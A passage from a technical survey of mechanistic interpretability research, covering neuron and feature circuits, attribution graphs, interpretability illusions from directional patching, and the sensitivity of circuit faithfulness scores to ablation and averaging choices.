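The choice of units could still rest on how easy they are to understand. The Transluce researchers examined a 500-neuron circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 19, activates negatively on plural subjects in English and, less consistently, positively on plural forms of the Spanish and Portuguese verb for "to be able to". The automatic description of its negative activations begins with "direct references to objects or concepts", which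 is much vaguer than plural subjects. The neurons with the largest effects at the subject are mostly in the middle layers. Those with the largest effects at the last noun are mostly in the late layers, where they relate to the form of the verb.

The number of connections is another obstacle. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

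Their method has a practical advantage for behaviours with no obvious corrupted prompt. When they repeated the search with only the clean prompts, measuring each neuron's contribution relative to zero, MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits. But they still used the difference between the two verb forms for evaluation, so a behaviour without a clear wrong answer would need another metric.

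### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead use features to replace the MLP layers. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a variant of the transcoder used earlier to imitate an MLP layer on the year task. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

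The researchers, who work at Anthropic, built the graph for a prompt in stages:

1. They replaced every MLP layer with transcoder features. In an 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These were prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.
2. For the prompt under study, they added back the transcoder's error at each layer and token position. They also froze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their original values. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original.
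3. They computed how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the logit of the chosen token.
4. They removed the nodes and edges with little influence on that logit. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.

The freezing makes the third step simple, because the input to a feature *t* becomes a sum over earlier nodes *s*:

input to *t* = Σ *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*, *t*)

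Here *a*(*s*) is the activation of the earlier node, and *w*(*s*, *t*) is a connection strength fixed for this prompt. Each term is one edge of the graph. The added errors guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match doesn't show that the mechanism is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked the graphs by changing features in the original model.

The 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these feed features that promote "DAG". Other features respond to being inside an acronym, or to the N already there.

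To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of one group of features at a time and observed the other groups. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the group that promotes "DA", as expected from the graph.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the model has to skip it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention can't show. The tests also held attention fixed, so they couldn't have revealed this effect either. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs.

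An arithmetic example gives a more exact test. For "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has one route for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if both had ended in 6, but it gave 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but not always its new value.

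An attribution graph doesn't need a corrupted prompt, because it explains the logit of a token rather than the difference between two prompts. The acronym graph therefore includes features that any acronym would activate. Patching in activations from another acronym prompt would miss those features, because it would leave them unchanged.

Each graph is limited to a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also computed connection strengths that apply to all prompts, but many of the strongest connections were between features that are never active together. Weighting the connections by how often the two features are active together removed many of these, but it also changed the ranking of the others.

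Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of notes on AI research, reports that the graphs gave a satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. "Satisfying" is a judgement rather than a metric score, but if the rate is right, the published examples are not typical of what a researcher would get from a new prompt.

The Transluce researchers repeated another of Anthropic's examples with neurons in 2026. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced the answer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups like those Anthropic had found, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not alter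 the top answer.

The agreement is notable because both the model and the units differ. But the researchers knew the earlier groups when they chose the 23 neurons, and they set the strength of the intervention separately for each group. A test on all 50 questions in their dataset is better evidence. Changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. The same researchers later developed ADAG (2026), which automates tracing and describing such graphs.

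### When a direction only seems to carry information

A feature is a direction, and researchers can also search for directions without an SAE. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output in the intended way when patched. To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, a researcher replaces only that part of the activation:

patched = *x*(B) + ( *v* · *x*(A) − *v* · *x*(B) ) *v*

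Here *x*(A) is the activation on the prompt that supplies the patch, and *x*(B) is the activation on the prompt that receives it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this patch can change the output even when the unit normally plays no part in the behaviour.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second would make plural verbs more likely if it were positive, but it is 0 on every real prompt. The plural prompt has the activation (1, 0) and the singular prompt has (−1, 0).

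| Patch from plural to singular | Resulting activation | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | None |
| Diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Favours the plural |

Along the diagonal, the two prompts differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to (−1, 0), giving (0, 1). The difference in the first coordinate has also changed the second, to a value it never has in normal use. A method that searches for effective directions would pick the diagonal, and the result would look like a representation of grammatical number.

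Makelov and colleagues found such a case in the indirect-object task. They used DAS to look for the position signal in MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 small and in the residual stream after it. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but an output of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. They patched between prompts whose first two names were in opposite order and measured how far the logit difference fell. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

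| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

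One direction in the MLP layer appears to carry much of the position signal, but swapping the whole layer slightly helps the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the researchers remove the part that later layers can't use. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks.

The same effect could explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers that causal tracing does not single out. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction in an MLP layer is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style edit. Such an edit could work by activating a normally inactive direction, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

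Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion, because activations from real inputs can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part. They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper, which turns a number *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value clearly carries the number to the output. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5, but the patch gives only 1.8 after Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of its direction, so the test would wrongly reject the third value.

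That result changes if the direction is scaled back up to length 1 after the disconnected part is removed, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires. With rescaling, the patch changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third value passes the test. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but expect it to make the discrepancy larger. However, the misleading direction passes too, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects it, so we can't tell from this toy network whether the test works.

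Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP layer made the model predict the wrong name at most 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. In their own work on another model, comparable patches succeeded about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several units often share a signal, so a unit that reliably halves the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

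The whole-layer result avoids much of this dispute because it doesn't require splitting a direction into parts. But the layer may either contain no position signal that the model uses, or contain two whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation implausible as a general explanation, because their results suggest that similar directions exist in many MLP layers. Wu and colleagues would count the cancellation as a discovery about the network. Geiger also co-wrote the later conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which keeps the term "illusion".

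Patching the whole activation takes little compute and can check any direction found by optimising for an effect. SAE features are less likely to be misleading in the way such directions can be, because they are trained to reconstruct activations, not to change the output. The features that Marks and colleagues trained on MLP outputs also can't include the disconnected dimensions, because the output matrix has already discarded them.

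### Models trained to have cleaner units

SAEs and transcoders are used to look for better units in a finished model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, instead trains new models with most weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so there are fewer edges to explain. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers prune the model to the parts needed for that task. The remaining neurons often correspond to natural concepts and have a few easily interpreted connections.

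Making the weights sparser reduces what a model of a given size can do. In a post about the paper, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers say that sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models directly. They also report preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an existing dense one. They mainly hope to train a moderately capable model that people can understand completely.

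The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results, then presents four lines of evidence that the pruned circuits misrepresent how the model works. It warns that searching for the smallest circuit that still performs a task can produce misleading explanations. Cleaner units don't remove this problem, because a small circuit can give the right answers using a different computation from the full model's.

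Other work uses single weights as units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether individual weights have their own explanations in two weight-sparse models and in dense models that include Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had them, far more than in the dense models. Most existing language models are dense, so researchers who want to explain them still have to choose between heads, neurons and learned features.

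## Scoring published circuits again under other rules

Wang and colleagues got 87% for the indirect-object circuit in a test where they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average and left each of the circuit's 26 heads intact only at the token positions where it has its role. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit under different rules. Some combinations of rules gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%.

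### Units or edges, averages or other prompts

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind such a test:

- how finely the graph divides the model
- whether the test ablates units, edges or whole paths from input to output
- what replaces the original activation
- whether the test distinguishes between token positions
- whether patching removes the clean information or restores it
- whether the test patches the circuit or everything outside it

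In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made all six choices the same way. Anyone who scores several published circuits with a single rule will therefore test some of them under a rule their discoverers never used.

Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads. Ablating heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads open, including those outside the circuit, whereas ablating edges closes those too.

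Suppose that in a proposed circuit, head A affects the output only through head B. In the full model, B adds 3.0 to the logit difference, A's direct path to the output subtracts 0.5, and a head outside the circuit adds 0.5, for a total of 3.0. If the test ablates only the outside head, the circuit scores 2.5, or 83% of the full model's score. If it ablates every edge outside the circuit, A's direct path is removed too, and the circuit scores 3.0, or 100%.

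The change also raised the real circuit's score. When edges were ablated and token positions were kept separate, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because that version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit.

| Change to the test | Effect on the indirect-object circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Substantially higher |
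| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, but significantly so only when ablating heads |
| Ignore the distinction between token positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first, like the milk sentence | Higher than with the indirect object first |

The same change can affect other circuits differently. The docstring circuit specifies token positions, but Heimersheim and Janiak ignored them when they tested it. The circuit scored poorly when Miller and colleagues took the positions into account, which suggests that its heads also matter at positions the description leaves out.

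Researchers also choose which parts of the model to leave running without counting them in the circuit. Marks and colleagues did this with the first two layers of Pythia-70M, whereas *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* does it only with the embeddings and the first layer.

### The replacement helps define the task

A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays shows why averages and resampling can give such different scores. The model, Pythia-2.8B, chooses between football, basketball and baseball, and each corrupted prompt names an athlete from a different sport. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the model's activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. When they used activations from the corrupted prompts instead, it was never right, because those activations supplied a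 specific wrong answer.

The circuit also scored 0% with resampling, but far higher with averages. With averages, it only has to produce the right sport when the rest of the model contributes no information about the athlete, whereas with resampling it has to outweigh what the rest of the model contributes. The original study aimed to find where the model recalls the sport, not a full circuit, so the low score doesn't refute it.

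If researchers replace the activations outside a circuit with zeros, a circuit for indirect objects would also need the parts that make the model predict a name at all. Miller and colleagues suggest replacing them with average activations if researchers want to explain only the choice between the two names.

The choice of replacement value also affects which circuit counts as correct in a compiled model. In the model that computes the proportion of "x" items, one edge from the input to an attention head carries only position information. That information is the same for every input, so resampling doesn't change it. The circuit therefore needs the edge only when the replacement is zeros, which erase the information.

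Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did poorly on the two compiled models with resampling, but they scored it against the edges that are necessary under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the edges that are necessary under resampling, ACDC and two other search methods recovered both circuits perfectly. The low scores therefore came at least partly from using a reference circuit made for a different ablation rule.

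### Averaging over prompts

Researchers also have to combine the results from many prompts into one score. They can add up the circuit's logit differences and divide by the full model's total, or compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. Suppose there are only two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.00 | 0.2 |
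| Total | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.85 | 0.6 |

The ratio of the totals is 0.85, but the mean of the two ratios is −0.05. The second prompt makes the mean negative, even though the circuit is closer to the full model on that prompt than on the first.

The mean of the ratios can also be higher than the ratio of the totals. If the circuit scored 0.4 on the second prompt, the ratio of the totals would be 0.98 and the mean of the ratios 2.45. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the totals. When Miller and colleagues averaged the ratios for the indirect-object circuit instead, the score rose substantially. On a few prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference. A single prompt at 20,000% among 1,000 prompts would add about 20 percentage points to the mean.

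Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined where such extreme scores come from. They measured the full model's effect on a prompt as the change in the metric between its corrupted and clean versions. They defined "unfaithfulness" as the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so 0 is the best value.

Researchers usually find one circuit for many prompts, and this could explain poor scores on single prompts if the circuit fits some of them badly. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find a separate circuit for each prompt. On one subject-verb agreement template in GPT-2 small, most of these circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one scored about 20.

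Across the prompts, unfaithfulness was highest where the full model's effect was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model, however, tended to grow with the effect, so the extreme scores came mainly from dividing by a very small number. These trends mostly held on the indirect-object, year and agreement tasks in two small models, although on the year task the absolute gap rose and then fell as the effect grew.

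Division is only part of the explanation. When the full model's effect is small, its important edges contribute much less than usual, but its many minor edges contribute nearly as much as they usually do. A circuit with a fixed number of edges then leaves out a larger share of what produces the answer.

Scores on a single prompt also don't reliably show whether a larger circuit is better. For the prompt with the extreme score, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 at a larger size. Wu and colleagues suggest that the smallest circuit happened to match the model on this prompt while computing something quite different on others. They therefore also report a "pessimistic" score for each circuit size, which is the worst value at that size or any larger one.

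They recommend dividing the circuit's total score over the whole dataset by the full model's total, because this gives little weight to prompts on which the model hardly shows the behaviour. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in this ratio. If the full model scores 2.0 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 4.0 and 0, the ratio is a perfect 1. Reporting the average absolute gap as well would reveal these errors, because the gap is 2.0 on both prompts.

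Wu and colleagues call the variation between prompts largely benign, while Miller and colleagues take it as a sign that a circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. For the indirect-object circuit, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, a spread that a few extreme ratios can't produce. Wu and colleagues tested circuits from their own search, not the published one, so their results don't establish how much of this spread is an artefact.

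Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst case as well as the average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for failures directly and, according to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found inputs on which published circuits diverge from the full model. A search like this should use an absolute measure of the difference, because using the ratio would mostly turn up prompts on which the full model has almost no preference.

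### Formal tests of a circuit

A score of 87% doesn't indicate how good a circuit has to be. Shi and colleagues instead state what a perfect circuit would do and use statistical tests to look for departures from it. They have three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. The test allows anything between 40% and 60%.
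- **Independence:** with the circuit ablated, the score of the rest of the model should have no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges, and measure the change. An edge counts as unnecessary if the data show that its effect does not exceed 90% of these changes.

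They used the set-up from Conmy and colleagues' work on ACDC, which ablates edges, so this was another new rule for the indirect-object circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
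| Years, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit had little effect on its faithfulness. Removing more sometimes improved its faithfulness and sometimes worsened it, perhaps because some heads work against the right answer.

The equivalence test considers which score is higher but not by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.01 above the model would fail, while one that scored 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the other half would pass. A pass in the equivalence or independence test can also mean the test was too weak to detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

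Two more tests, added because the strict ones are so demanding, compare a circuit with random circuits. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The indirect-object circuit passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the full model's edges.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit fails if it lacks even one crucial edge. If a behaviour needed 20 particular edges and a random circuit had a 90% chance of including each one, only about 12% of random circuits would include them all. Shi and colleagues estimated how often their random circuits contained the whole published circuit, and found that this largely explained how often the random circuits matched the published one's faithfulness.

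A circuit passes the partial necessity test if ablating it does more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits found in trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any of the model's edges, the docstring circuit failed and the other three still passed. But this test measures only damage, which can depend heavily on the corrupted prompts, as it did for the year circuit.

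### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

A score with no absolute meaning might still show which of two circuits is better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests this on four tasks in trained models (indirect objects, years, docstrings and acronyms) and ten in small models with known circuits. The researchers compared only circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 held-out prompts. On the years task, they instead counted how often it gave a later year. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the held-out prompts.

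They first made the circuits by hand, so that no search method could explain the results. They took a published or known circuit and replaced between one part and 75% of its parts with others, making 30 random versions for each number of replacements. On the four tasks in trained models, faithfulness misranked 4–8% of the pairs of edited circuits when both measures used resampling. When faithfulness used zeros instead, it misranked 19–53% of the pairs.

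The researchers then ran four search methods 30 times on each task, with different prompts each time. They compared circuits from the same method on the same task. The table covers the four tasks in trained models. For misranked pairs, the figure in brackets is the average loss in held-out performance, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with better faithfulness.

| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
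|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Learned edge mask | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The largest loss, 11.75 points, therefore applies only to circuits from the learned mask, scored by KL divergence with zeros as the replacement. That figure is an average over misranked pairs only. Over all pairs, including those that faithfulness ranked correctly, the average loss is about 5 points. With resampling instead of zeros, the average loss for the same circuits is 1.96 points over misranked pairs and about 0.3 over all pairs.

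The learned mask also found some very poor circuits. On average, its acronym circuits gave the same answer as the full model only 33% of the time, compared with 88% for the published circuit. Such large differences in quality make large losses possible.

The held-out test always uses resampling, which makes replacing with zeros or averages look worse. A circuit that works well with zeros but poorly with resampling counts as the worse circuit, although another held-out test might rank it higher. The resampling column is the fairest comparison because it uses the same replacement rule as the test, so a change of rule can't cause misranking there.

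Some of the misranking could come from chance or from the difference between the two measures, since KL divergence covers the whole prediction and agreement covers only the answer. In the experiment with edited circuits, the median loss under resampling was 1 point. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is 3 answers out of 300, because each of the 100 prompts had three sets of replacement activations. But 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs had losses of at least 5 points, which is harder to explain by chance.

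The researchers attribute misranking partly to "context distortion". The units in a circuit normally receive input from the rest of the model, and they may behave differently when that input is replaced. One circuit may then score higher than another because the replacements disrupt it less, not because it is closer to the model's own computation.

To test this, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one combination reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 of those 96, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

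With so many attempts, some successes on the first set of prompts could be luck, but the check on the second set makes that less likely. The restored signals may also have given a circuit information it could not compute alone, so *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* presents the restoration as a diagnosis, not as a better score.

The held-out test doesn't establish which circuit is closer to the model's mechanism either, because two different computations can give the same answers. Its result also depends on the metric. When edges were ablated by resampling, the published indirect-object circuit agreed with the full model on 99% of held-out prompts, much higher than the original 87%, but agreement doesn't measure how much higher the circuit scores the right name than the wrong one.

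### Choosing the replacement that does least damage

Li and Janson proposed another way to deal with unsuitable replacements in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024). They replace a unit's activation with the constant that gives the model the lowest average loss:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of L( model with the unit set to *a* )

The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about any particular one. If the loss still rises, the model relied on information that varies between prompts.

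Suppose a unit outputs 0 on half of the prompts and 4 on the others, and later layers work badly with any input between the two. The average is 2, a value the unit never produces, so mean ablation would remove the information and also disrupt those layers. Optimal ablation could set the unit to 0 or 4 and avoid most of the disruption.

By definition, no other constant, including zero and the average, can give a lower loss on the same prompts. Resampling from random prompts can't either, because the average loss over many replacement values can't be lower than the loss for the best one. This doesn't hold for matched pairs, where the replacement depends on the clean prompt.

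The method assumes that the best constant represents missing information and doesn't otherwise help with the task. Whether this holds depends on the dataset. If every prompt in an agreement task had a plural subject, a constant that favoured plural verbs would give a low loss even if nothing in the circuit detected number. Including as many singular subjects as plural ones would prevent this.

The best constants also depend on what the test ablates, so two circuits would usually get different ones. Each circuit then runs with the constants that suit it best, which should reduce the advantage of a circuit that merely happens to work well with a particular replacement. But no constant can restore signals that normally change from prompt to prompt, so optimal ablation can't remove context distortion completely.

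### What a score supports under a declared rule

A faithfulness score supports a narrow claim if researchers fix the scoring rule in advance. For the indirect-object circuit, the claim is that 26 heads at specified positions produce 87% of the full model's average logit difference on 15 templates when researchers replace the other heads' outputs with their averages over three-name prompts. This is evidence that the 26 heads carry most of the information needed to choose between the names under those conditions. It doesn't show that the published edges are right, or that the circuit works equally well on each prompt.

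Declaring the rule beforehand matters because researchers could otherwise run every version of the test and report only the score closest to 100%. Choosing between heads and edges, averages and resampling, and separate and combined positions already gives eight versions. The declaration also needs to include the metric, the method of averaging over prompts, the prompts that supply the replacements, and any parts of the model that are left intact but not counted as part of the circuit.

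The circuit's description settles some of these choices. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit consists of edges, and distinguishing between token positions if it specifies them.

Scores under the same rule can also show how a circuit improves as it grows, and Wu and colleagues still consider them informative for this purpose. The scores are less reliable for choosing between circuits of equal size, particularly when they are close. To compare such circuits, researchers can check their answers on new prompts and repeat the test with different replacement activations. If the circuits' ranking changes, the scores don't justify preferring either one.

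## Copying common and rare tokens: different circuits, same computation

Researchers also compare circuits to see whether a model handles two kinds of input differently. If a search finds different edges for each, they may conclude that the model has two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests that inference on a task where the rule stays the same and only the tokens change.

### One rule, five sets of tokens

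Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. If a prompt starts with "river table cloud stone paper lamp" and ends with "river table cloud stone paper", the next word should be "lamp". In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the second copy of the first five words, so the prompt gives no reason to expect "lamp".

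The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their training text is public, so anyone can count how often each token occurs in it. In the main experiment, each prompt used words from only one of four frequency bands (low, medium, high and very high). A control condition drew on all four bands and chose common words more often. The researchers used only lowercase whole words and matched the bands for word length, which left 703 words in each band.

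They ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on every combination of five models and five conditions. Each combination had three runs, each with newly chosen words, for a total of 75 circuits. They set ACDC's threshold using the control condition alone, so separate tuning can't explain differences between bands.

The four larger models predict the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every frequency band. Pythia-70M does so only 30% of the time with low-frequency words and 67% with very high-frequency ones, so its circuits are harder to interpret.

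### Comparing the edges

The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
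| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from different bands overlap less than circuits from the same band, by a small but statistically reliable amount. Two circuits of 2,000 edges would share about 1,112 edges at the within-band overlap of 0.385, and about 1,072 at the between-band overlap of 0.366. Most of the difference between bands therefore also appears when researchers repeat the search within one band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs on the same band.

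A researcher who ran the search once per band would not see this. In Pythia-1.4B, they would find nearly half of each circuit's edges missing from the other, which could easily look like specialisation. The low-frequency circuits were also slightly larger in the four larger models, which could suggest that rare words need extra parts.

### Running each circuit on the other conditions

The researchers then tested every circuit on the prompts from the other four conditions. Accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points on average (last two columns of the table).

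However, the circuits did not transfer equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands were right 92.1% of the time on the two higher bands, while circuits from the higher bands were right only 71.7% of the time on the lower ones. The researchers attribute the difference to circuit size, since the low-frequency circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the high-frequency ones.

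The researchers tested what the remaining edges do by adding some of them to a strict core, the edges present in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this core alone retained only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding edges from one band's circuit raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the other conditions, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the circuit's own band.

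*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, but the researchers may have added every edge outside the strict core. The gains equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model, even though the paper reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing beyond the more widely shared ones. If the researchers did add every edge outside the core, the result repeats the transfer test and isn't separate evidence about the edges unique to one band.

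Other results suggest that those edges matter little. Between 87% and 93% of them appeared in only one of the three runs, and alone they achieved 0% accuracy. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all models above 70M. This core can include edges that a particular band's circuit lacks, so it contains more than the edges common to all five circuits.

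A small advantage for a circuit's own condition remained (1.6 to 2.9 points) and was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers consider it a product of resampling, because it vanished with zero ablation and was not significant with mean ablation. This evidence is weak for the three largest models, because zero ablation left them with almost no accuracy to compare. With mean ablation, their advantage was larger than with resampling (4.8 to 6.9 points) but varied too much to be significant. A slight specialisation is therefore still possible.

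The result doesn't depend entirely on ACDC. EAP-IG, which ranks edges by gradients, found circuits with an edge overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC's. These circuits performed at most 4.6 points better on their own condition, and some performed worse there.

### Exchanging activations between bands

The third comparison uses the full model instead of the circuits. The researchers took the residual stream at the final token of one prompt, inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. In models with more than 70M parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

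Swaps in the first three layers never transferred the answer. They worked best late in the model, for example at layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By then, the final token's activation may already contain the word to be copied. Swaps would also work between two mechanisms that found the word in different ways but stored it in the same form. The swaps show that the models store the answer in a common format across bands, but they are weaker evidence that the models find it the same way in each band.

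The heads in the strict core are better evidence on that point. Previous token heads and induction heads, which together copy repeated sequences, are more common in the core than elsewhere. In Pythia-1.4B, the core contained all 25 heads that attended to the answer the way induction heads do.

Frequency does have some effect on processing. The logit lens, which reads predictions from intermediate layers, shows that the model settles on rare words 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. The cause is unclear.

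### A task with two real mechanisms

A pipeline that cannot detect differences would also report that all the bands use the same mechanism. The researchers therefore needed a positive control, a case where they knew two mechanisms existed.

Ten small four-layer transformers were trained on a task with two rules. A cue token at the start of the prompt indicates which rule applies. With one cue, the model must find the last token's earlier occurrence and output the token that followed it. With the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the last token in a table it memorised during training.

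Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules relied on different parts of the model. In six models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP layers after the first layer did the reverse. The researchers ran the rest of the pipeline only on these six.

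Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. When tested on the other rule, they chose the right answer from two options only 57.7% of the time, and guessing would score about 50%.

The pipeline can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct. The control doesn't show that the pipeline would detect a subtler difference in a pretrained model, because the researchers kept only networks with a clean split between attention and MLP layers.

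They also estimated that a circuit's advantage on its own condition must be at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, for the transfer test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test could miss smaller advantages. It also could not detect two bands using the same edge at different token positions, because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions together. It would also miss specialised features inside a head or MLP layer.

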